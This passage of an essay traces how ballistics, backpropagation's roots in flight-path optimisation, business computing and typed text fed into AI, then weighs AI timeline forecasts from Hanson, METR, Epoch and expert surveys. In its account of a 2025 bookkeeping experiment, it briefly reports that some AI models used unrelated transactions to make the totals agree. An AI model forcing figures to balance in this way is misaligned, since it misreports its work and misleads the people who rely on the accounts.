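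It is less clear that AI needed this route. *Military Roots* describes several others. By 1940 engineers at National Cash Register had a prototype electronic calculator, and John Atanasoff at Iowa State had a working electronic adder, which he showed to ENIAC's co-designer Mauchly in 1941. Governments first spent heavily on electronic computing machines for codebreaking, not ballistics, and radar research supplied the fast circuits. Somebody would probably have built a general electronic computer by the early 1950s even if the Army had not needed firing tables. But the codebreaking machines were secret and ENIAC was relatively open, so the Army's need for firing tables may have contributed more to publicizing electronic computing than to making it possible.

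### Flight paths and backpropagation

Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, is also connected to ballistics. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Around 1960, aerospace engineers used much the same calculation to improve flight paths.

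For example, a sled on a frictionless track gets a push at the start of each of three seconds, and each push adds to its speed. Three pushes of 1 metre per second give speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, so the sled travels 6 metres. The target is 20 metres away, so the sled falls 14 metres short.

To correct the pushes, start from the end. An extra metre per second in the last push affects only the last second, so it adds 1 metre. In the second push it adds 2 metres, and in the first 3. If the error is the square of the miss, its rate of change for each push is −2 × 14 × that number of metres. Changing each push by a hundredth of this amount, in the direction that reduces the error, gives:

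| Push | Effect of an extra 1 m/s | Rate of change of the error | Old push | New push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 m | −84 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Second | 2 m | −56 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Third | 1 m | −28 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The sled now travels 9.92 metres. Each further round cuts the miss by 28 per cent, and after ten rounds the miss is about half a metre.

A real aircraft is more complicated because the effect of each control setting depends on the speed and height at the time. The engineer first calculates the whole path forward, much as for a firing table, then works backward through it once to find all the effects. In *Gradient Theory of Optimal Flight Paths*, Kelley (1960) used this method to improve, step by step, a spacecraft's path from Earth's orbit to Mars's on a solar sail. In *A Steepest-Ascent Method for Solving Optimum Programming Problems*, Bryson and Denham (1962) found the fastest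 climb for a supersonic interceptor. The method needed digital computers. In the early 1950s, engineers at Hughes had tried and failed to solve a similar problem for a gliding missile on the best analogue machines.

A neural network can be described as a system being steered, with layers in place of time steps and weights in place of steering inputs. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) writes the network in this form, with each layer's state calculated from the previous layer's. In *Artificial Neural Networks, Back Propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson Gradient Procedure* (1990), Stuart Dreyfus treats training as a standard problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system as well as possible.

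The backward sweep saves a great deal of computation. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English, had 18,629 weights. Testing a small change in each weight separately would have taken 18,630 runs for every adjustment. In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) quotes the mathematician Philip Wolfe's estimate that calculating a function together with all its rates of change usually takes only about 1.5 times as much computation as calculating the function alone.

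The mathematics came from work on flight paths first, but AI researchers didn't necessarily learn it there. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists Kelley and Bryson, then a simpler derivation by Stuart Dreyfus in 1962, then a 1970 master's thesis by the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa, which gave the method in a general form without mentioning neural networks. The list follows the order of publication, and the people on it may never have read each other. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in long calculations and had no particular interest in optimisation.

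David Rumelhart, a psychologist, did the most to bring backpropagation into AI, through a 1986 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. He had found the method in 1982 by extending a rule that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used to train a single artificial neuron. The online history *backstory of backpropagation* quotes an interview in which he acknowledged the control theorists of the 1960s but said that "no one had really done anything with them". His group hadn't known there were any precursors.

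Paul Werbos, who had studied decision and control, is a better link. He worked out backpropagation for neural networks in the early 1970s. In *Using Adaptive Dynamic Programming to Understand and Replicate Brain Intelligence*, he says he needed it for a design that approximated the Bellman equation, a central tool of optimal control. But he also traced the idea to Freud's theory of psychic energy, which he was trying to put into mathematics. By his account, Yu-Chi Ho, co-author with Bryson of a leading textbook on optimal control, was one of the Harvard examiners who doubted that backpropagation would work. Ho's doubt suggests that the step from flight paths to neural networks was not obvious, even to an expert in optimal control.

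*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) calls the histories of backpropagation and the general backward method "intertwined", which is fair as long as it doesn't imply that each researcher learned the method from an earlier one. Neural networks would probably have got backpropagation at about the same time without Kelley and Bryson's work on flight paths. Griewank's list of people who reached the backward method includes chemical engineers, circuit designers, a compiler researcher and Griewank himself, in 1987. Many of them found it while doing ordinary numerical work on computers, so numerical computing as a whole has a better claim to have contributed to backpropagation than flight-path calculations do. Even so, Rumelhart doesn't seem to have used their results.

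### Business customers and cheaper hardware

Neural networks also needed much more computing power. Minsky knew of Werbos's idea but didn't consider it practical, partly because he thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Hinton gave up his preferred method, the Boltzmann machine, only after simulations showed how slowly it learned, and he said he would still have believed in it without them.

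Accounting helped pay for the computers used in early AI research. Punched-card record-keeping helped IBM through the Depression, and the company later built the 704, which ran both the perceptron and Bernstein's chess program. IBM also offered universities its cheaper 650, which sold mainly to businesses, at discounts of up to 60 per cent if they taught computing courses. Carnegie Tech, where Newell and Simon worked, got one in 1956.

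Businesses bought computers in far larger numbers than laboratories did. IBM built 19 of its 701, a scientific computer introduced in 1952, whose customers were mostly military agencies and their contractors. It built more than 10,000 of the 1401, a business computer introduced in 1959. Sales on that scale gave manufacturers a reason to make computers cheaper and more reliable. Payroll and billing were among the first uses that managers could justify, though firms also used computers for stock control and bookings.

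Business demand passes the counterfactual test better than ENIAC does, because several groups were close to building an electronic computer, but no other customers could easily have replaced businesses. Without business customers, computers might have remained expensive machines for governments and laboratories for much longer. AI might also have developed differently, because training a neural network takes far more calculation than running a program like the Logic Theorist.

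### What word processing supplied

Word processing, along with spreadsheets and games, gave offices and households a reason to buy personal computers. These computers also have a link to early AI research through Hoff, who gave up neural networks when he and Widrow couldn't train more than one layer, and went to Intel, where he helped to invent the microprocessor. But games did more for AI hardware than word processing did. The image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks in 2012 ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Word processing may have helped less directly, by spreading the computers that such cards fit into.

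Machine-readable text is the stronger example of what ordinary computing contributed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 225 billion words. A typist who enters 60 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 31,000 years to type that much, and no laboratory would have paid for it. The text was available because people had already typed it into computers for their own purposes. Most of it came from web pages rather than word-processor files, so word processing deserves only part of the credit. Laboratories could have scanned printed books instead, but that would have been slower and introduced more errors.

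Spelling correction is related to language models in another way. A basic checker only looks words up, but a statistical one also estimates which word the writer meant. Suppose someone types "The shipment will leve on Monday". The program multiplies the probability of each candidate word in that position by the probability of the typing error. With invented figures:

| Intended word | Probability after "will" | Probability of typing "leve" instead | Product |
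|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 |
| level | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.000000004 |

"Leave" is 50 times more likely overall, although the typing error itself is less common. The first column of probabilities is a tiny language model. GPT-3 makes the same kind of prediction, but from up to about 2,000 tokens of preceding text instead of one word.

Today's language models are related to spelling checkers but did not develop from them. In 1991, Eric Mays, Fred Damerau and Robert Mercer of IBM published a context-based spelling corrector that borrowed a word-prediction model from the company's research on speech recognition. That research in turn drew on statistics and information theory.

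| Contribution | Did it reach AI? | Would AI have come later or differently without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Army money for ENIAC and the stored-program design | Documented | Plausible, by a few years |
| Flight-path optimisation, through backpropagation | Documented as earlier mathematics, weak as an influence | Weak |
| Business spending on computers | Documented | Plausible, and probably by many years |
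| Word processing, through personal computers | Plausible | Weak |
| Text typed into computers | Documented | Plausible, and hard to doubt for language models |
| Statistical spelling correction | Weak | Weak |

### What AI gave to ordinary computing

AI research also contributed to computing. Haigh argues that its biggest contributions came from building infrastructure rather than from replicating thought. AI researchers needed better tools because they were trying to write programs that strained the machines of the day.

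McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp for AI, because languages made for arithmetic were awkward for handling formulas and proofs. A Lisp program constantly makes lists and stops using them, and the abandoned lists would soon fill the memory. McCarthy therefore invented garbage collection. The collector starts from the lists the program still has a name for, follows references from list to list, and frees every list it hasn't reached.

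The National Research Council traces Lisp's influence to many later languages, including Java, which also manages memory automatically. McCarthy was also an early advocate of time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. Project MAC, the time-sharing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI research. Word processing owes something to AI too, because Jerome Saltzer wrote RUNOFF, an early program for laying out documents, for MIT's first time-sharing system in 1964.

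A modern payroll program written in Java also depends on an idea from McCarthy's AI research. Hardly anyone would describe his work as progress toward payroll software, although in a way it was, if helping to cause something is enough to count as progress toward it.

### Electricity, glass and bicycles

A bigger problem with the causal sense of progress is that it seems to include too much. ENIAC ran on electricity and had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, most of them with glass envelopes. Without power stations and glassmakers, neither ENIAC nor the Logic Theorist would have existed. If ballistics was progress toward AI because it helped to produce computers, then glassmaking, which began thousands of years earlier, seems to have been progress toward AI as well.

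Counting only large contributions would still include electricity, which made a larger difference than any payroll program. Counting only work intended as a contribution to AI would exclude glass, but it would also exclude business computing and work on flight paths, and it would include AI projects that led nowhere. Counting only what helped AI much more than it helped other fields would exclude the stored-program design, which helped everyone who uses a computer. It might exclude even backpropagation, since Griewank names weather forecasting and oceanography among the earliest uses of the backward method.

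A better limit is to count only what AI's builders carried over into their systems as a method, a design or information. The Wright brothers paid for their first aeroplanes with the profits of a bicycle shop and drove the propellers with chains and sprockets like those on a bicycle. Under this limit, the chain drive counts as a contribution to the aeroplane but the bicycle sales don't, even though the money was just as necessary.

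By this rule, the stored-program design counts, and so does the text that people typed. The mathematics of flight paths would have counted if Rumelhart had taken it from the engineers. Glass, electricity and IBM's income from payroll customers don't count. The rule leaves some cases unclear, because a chip can become cheaper partly through better design and partly through large sales. But it separates the useful inventions that came out of early computing from the jobs that paid for them. Calculating a correct firing table for a howitzer was one of those jobs, and nobody needed the table to build the Logic Theorist.

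### Models that run ordinary programs

Some ordinary software now works alongside AI. Suppose a user asks a language model for the take-home pay of someone who worked 37.5 hours at $24.80 an hour and pays 22 per cent in tax. The model can write a few lines of code that multiply the hours by the rate and subtract the tax. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the code and returns $725.40, which the model puts into its answer. The arithmetic is still routine computation, as it was on ENIAC, but the model chooses the method and writes out the steps, which was the job of ENIAC's coders.

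Letting an AI model run ordinary programs can make a large difference to its results. In April 2025 OpenAI reported how its o4-mini model did on that year's AIME, an American school mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model got 92.7 per cent right on its own and 99.5 per cent when it could write and run Python programs. Some of the gain may have come from trying large numbers of possibilities by computer, which pupils with pencil and paper can't do. OpenAI warned against comparing the higher score with those of models that had no tools.

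Bookkeeping requires judgement as well as arithmetic. In July 2025 the accounting-software company Penrose gave several AI models a year of a real firm's records, with tools for working on them, and asked them to close the books each month. The best models were more than 95 per cent accurate in the early months, but their mistakes accumulated, and by the end of the year some balances were wrong by over 15 per cent. Some models used unrelated transactions to make the totals agree. The difficulty was mostly in deciding what each payment was for, a task people still did when firms first computerised their accounts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is better evidence of what makes bookkeeping hard than of what AI can do now.

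Whether the interpreter is part of the AI system depends on what "part" means. The system would be worse at arithmetic without it, so in that sense it is a part, but so is the power supply. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for a stronger sense in 1998. In their example, a man with memory loss always carries a notebook and trusts what he has written in it, and they consider the notebook part of his mind. A model that relies on an interpreter for every sum may be in a similar position. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, it would not follow that the interpreter was intelligent before a model used it.

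The same applies to old software. A firm could let an AI model operate a payroll program from 1985, and the program would calculate wages as it always had. It would be part of an AI system while the firm kept the two connected. But if that made the program a step toward AI in 1985, every program that a model might one day use would already be one, including those that nobody ever connects to a model.

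## What follows for claims that AI progress is already well under way

Suppose everyone agreed to date AI progress from the first firing table that a machine calculated. They could still disagree about how close machines are to matching people, because the date settles less than it seems to. The argument for the early milestones concludes that AI progress has been under way since the 1940s and is further along than people admit. It is tempting to add that the rest must be coming soon. That makes three separate claims:

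- Progress began long ago.
- Machines have covered much of the distance.
- They will cover the rest soon.

An early start doesn't imply that much of the work is done or that the end is near. If someone began a novel in 1990 and has written only two chapters, the early start is a reason to expect a long wait for the ending.

### How the start date affects a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines could do none of people's tasks in 1945 and can do 40 per cent of them in 2026. If progress was even, machines gained just under half a percentage point a year, and at that pace the remaining 60 points would take about 120 years. If instead 10 of the 40 points came after 2012, the recent pace is about 0.7 points a year, and the remaining 60 would take 84 years. If that pace also doubles every 14 years, machines would gain 20 points in the next 14 years and 40 in the 14 after that,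 so they could do all of the tasks by 2054.

| Assumed pace | Years for the remaining 60 points | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Average since 1945 | About 120 | About 2147 |
| Average since 2012 | 84 | 2110 |
| Average since 2012, doubling every 14 years | 28 | 2054 |

The 1945 start date affects only the top row. If the count starts instead in 1890, when Hollerith's punched-card machines handled the US census, the same 40 points took 136 years, and the rest would take 204 at that average pace. Extending the average pace therefore gives a later finish the earlier the count starts, but the start date hardly matters if the pace keeps doubling.

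Whether the first computers count makes little difference either. Suppose 5 of the 40 points came before 1956. Leaving them out gives 35 points in 70 years, or half a point a year, and at that rate the remaining 60 points would again take 120 years.

Machines that can do very few human tasks could also be close to doing nearly all of them. If a machine could do 3 per cent of human tasks and its share doubled every two years, it would reach 96 per cent in ten years.

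Nobody knows what percentage of the progress toward AI is complete. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of human abilities, but that doesn't mean machines can do 57 per cent of jobs. The share of jobs they can do depends on which year's jobs are counted.

### Hanson's survey of how far AI had come

The economist Robin Hanson, who thinks intelligence consists of many separate tools, asked AI researchers for estimates of progress. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that his own area, the use of probability in AI, had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few colleagues roughly agreed. At that rate, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

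He kept asking people until 2017. Their answers ranged from less than 0.5 per cent, for programs that explain themselves in terms people understand, to 20 per cent, for processing ordinary language. Two specialists in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, said programs in their field had already reached or passed human level twenty years earlier. At first nobody reported acceleration, but from 2014 several people did.

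Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived of it twenty years before because, he wrote, one can always look back and define areas in which there has been great progress. Ballistics, accounting and word processing were chosen after machines had succeeded at them, so that success is weak evidence of how fast machines were advancing on everything else.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* turns such answers into dates. A researcher who has worked in a field for five years, and thinks it has come a fifth of the way in that time, would expect it to take another twenty. Hanson's 15 or so answers give a median of 372 years from 2020. A larger survey of machine-learning researchers, from 2016, gives much shorter times, which depend heavily on how long people had been in the field:

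| Time in the field | Researchers | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 |
| Everyone | 107 | 36 |

This resembles the invented example, except that each person's start date is the beginning of their career. People who had watched for longer included the slower years in their averages. AI Impacts also suggests that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Eight people are too few to show which explanation is right. But 67 per cent of all respondents thought progress was accelerating, and if it continued to accelerate, every figure in the table is too long.

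### Why Hanson still expected a long wait

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson still put human-level AI at least a century away. Someone who doesn't know how much work remains, but expects it to take 200 years on average, might give human-level AI a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year. Hanson said that if researchers know they are only halfway after many decades, finishing within the next five years is much less likely than those odds imply, so in this argument an early start supports a slow forecast.

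His reasoning depends on progress coming in many small steps rather than a few large ones. As evidence, he described the record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total improvement. He also cited earlier booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 1990s, when people were as impressed by the latest demonstrations as they were by AlphaGo.

Hanson has not shortened his forecast much since then. After the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E became news, he said in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that his median date for this was roughly 2150 and that he was pretty sure it wouldn't happen within thirty years. He argued from income. Far more goes to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, whose share had risen very slowly. The host of the podcast Doom Debates,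 who debated him in 2024, reports in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate* that Hanson still thought AGI could take a hundred years and still judged progress by how many jobs machines had taken.

Machines can improve rapidly without taking over jobs rapidly. Hanson suggests in *This Time Isn’t Different* that jobs may differ enormously in how good a machine must be to take them over. Suppose the required ability is spread evenly over 20 powers of ten, and machines become ten times better every decade. Their share of jobs then grows linearly, by 5 percentage points a decade, even though their ability grows exponentially. After 80 years they are 100 million times better and have taken over 40 per cent of jobs, and the remaining 60 per cent takes another 120 years.

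This explains how computers could improve so much after 1945 without putting most people out of work. It is less useful for predicting the future, because nobody has measured how jobs are spread across levels of ability. If half of the remaining jobs needed about the same level, machines would take all of them within a decade or so. Language models give some reason to suspect that jobs cluster this way, since the same model can translate, write programs and answer customers' letters.

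### Gradual progress and slow diffusion

Tomasik also thinks AI progress started early and has a long way to go. He sees no sharp line between AI and the rest of computing, and expects a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society change together as AI improves in small steps. He put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75 per cent, barring major disasters. He expects partial versions of AGI to upend society many times before anyone finishes a complete one. He wrote much of this in 2014, well before today's language models.

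CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, uses similar words for something much faster. In its textbook, it defines a slow takeoff as one in which capabilities improve gradually over months or years, and notes that people often call this a "soft takeoff". Progress since ENIAC has taken decades, which is far too slow to fit that definition.

Gradual progress can still be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Tom Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. That would average about 27 percentage points a year, compared with half a point in the invented example.

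Narayanan and Kapoor, who described progress in computing as a ladder of generality, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of their argument, an advance passes through four stages:

1. Researchers invent a method.
2. Companies build products with it.
3. People and firms start using the products.
4. Organisations change their procedures, rules and habits to suit them.

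Later stages also feed back into earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix by seeing a system in use. The chess program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars, however, have taken about two decades, because engineers have to test them on real roads to find out what goes wrong.

Measures of adoption can mislead as well. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

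ENIAC was working in 1946, but American banks began printing machine-readable account numbers only around 1960, and typing pools lasted even longer. Someone who counts these early milestones as AI progress therefore has more evidence that such progress takes decades to reach everyone.

*Lab vs. Life* also suggests two replies. AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, so that firms needn't reorganise around it, and firms or countries that adopt it early might outcompete more cautious ones. Payroll programs didn't adapt themselves to existing jobs, so their history is no guide to whether AI could. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that his framework could fail after a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But he denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

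Slow adoption doesn't show that machines lack an ability. A machine could match people at nearly everything years before most employers used it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI spreads slowly through the economy even if machines are already most of the way to matching human abilities.

### Whether the pace changed in 2024

The best evidence against extending the old average comes from measurements of recent models. One is METR's time horizon, which *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) explains as the time people take to do the software tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person an hour.

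*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, which is 3.6-fold growth per year, but every 89 days since 2024, which is 17-fold. A correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, equal to only about a month's growth at the faster rate. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

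The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch finds that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. It has since risen by around 15 points a year without clearly speeding up again. The scale has no fixed endpoint, so the index can show changes in the pace of progress but not how much progress remains.

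Neither series goes back far enough to show a break with the trend since 1945. METR's begins in 2019, and its measure would give odd results for early computers because a time horizon depends heavily on the set of tasks used. ENIAC could calculate a trajectory that took a person about 20 hours, so if firing tables were the only task, its time horizon in 1946 would have been at least 20 hours. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview, tested in 2026, with "at least 16 hours", and says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

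Estimates of AI progress also depend on the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at some software projects that would take people years or even decades, if the projects are easy to check and need few new ideas. If the AI had to succeed nine times out of ten, the forecast would fall to projects that take people hours or days.

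Even at the slower rate, with a doubling every 196 days, the time horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in less than four years if the trend continues. That is about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a machine with a one-year horizon on software tasks could do most other work than about whether the pace changed in 2024.

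Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead expect rapid progress, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they say that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They had used METR's horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to measure how much extra speed AI gives programmers and project its growth. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles each year, they will be 5 times as fast after three years. With the new methods, their forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

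Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) doubts that benchmarks in general can show when AI will be able to do people's jobs. It applies this criticism even to OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work tasks that hundreds of experts helped build.

Recent forecasts have nonetheless mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he says he underestimated progress too.

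Eighteen months of fast progress don't guarantee more. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor points out that almost any fast-growing company would eventually take over the world economy if it kept growing as it did over a few good years. People don't expect this, because they know what would stop the growth. The objection applies equally to Hanson's method, since extending a slow average also assumes that its causes will continue.

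### Claims that AGI has arrived

In August 2025, some people took GPT-5 as proof that AGI was not imminent. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* rejects this and quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who still thought the industry "pretty well on track" to be able to build a very powerful system by the end of 2026. A year later, many people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived. In September 2026, Expansión published an article headlined "AGI has arrived", but it reported that Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Astra had nearly mastered the ARC Prize Foundation's games with one of two harnesses, but the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

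Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who tries to avoid changing his standard by asking whether in 2006 he would have agreed that the news of recent weeks looked like the start of a Singularity, a period of runaway change driven by AI. He answers yes and says he won't take it back. He still unloads his own dishwasher, but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

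Fixing the standard in advance is fair, though Aaronson has to rely on his memory of what he would have said. His standard is also for whether something has begun, which is easier to meet than a standard for whether machines now match people at most mental work.

*Superintelligence is already here, today* makes a similar case that starts with early computers. It says that a hundred years ago most people would have counted fast calculation and memorisation as part of "intelligence", and that they reserved the word for other abilities once machines had these. This is nearly premise 4, but the paper gives a respectable reason for the change, which is that people saw how narrow the machines were. The date it chooses is also rather late, since quick calculation had lost most of its prestige by then.

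In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the writer Freddie deBoer says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him effects that are already happening. This standard protects him from hype, but it also means he will accept a correct forecast only after it has come true. The bet he offers, which covers the next three years, would at least show who was right.

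| Standard | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's | What he would have said in 2006 about the news of 2026 | A Singularity has begun |
| Hanson's | How much of people's paid work machines have taken | Human-level AI is probably a century or so away |
| deBoer's | Effects that someone can show now | The extreme claims are unproven |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' | Share of a list of human abilities | GPT-5 was a little over halfway in 2025 |

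These people could agree on every fact about what AI can do and still give different answers. Someone could accept both Aaronson's answer and Hanson's if mathematicians are no longer the only ones who can prove theorems but most workers still have their jobs.

A sceptic has moved the goalposts only if their own standard has changed, so it isn't enough that a machine has met someone else's. Hanson, for example, was already judging AI by jobs before GPT-3 existed. Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their definition in 2025, before Astra appeared, so he wouldn't be inventing a new test if he judged Astra by it.

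### What expert surveys ask

Surveys of experts don't settle the matter, partly because the answers change with the definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* found almost the same date, 36.6 years away, for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

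Some researchers in the same series of surveys answered a question about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their answers give much later dates than answers to the question about tasks, by 69 years in the 2023 survey, even though the two questions sound nearly the same. Both are about what machines could do rather than what employers would choose, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap. Perhaps people who picture a whole occupation notice duties that they forget when they picture a list of tasks. Hanson takes such inconsistencies as a reason to distrust the usual forecasts of 40 or 50 years, but they are also a reason to distrust the later dates.

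The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In June 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises how an earlier question framed its scenarios for AI progress. It also mentions a survey by the institute in which different wording changed people's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. An effect that large is probably unusual, and extinction is harder to forecast than AI's skills, but it is a good reason to check how a question was worded before interpreting the answers.

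Even a forecast of rapid AI progress doesn't imply explosive economic growth. Klement's investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public to suppose that AI advances rapidly to something like AGI by 2030. By Klement's account, respondents expected economic growth to speed up substantially, but only the AI industry's own specialists expected it to exceed 4 per cent a year. Hanson, by contrast, thinks the economy could double every few months once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as people. These forecasts are far apart, even allowing for the fact that the survey covers only the next few years.
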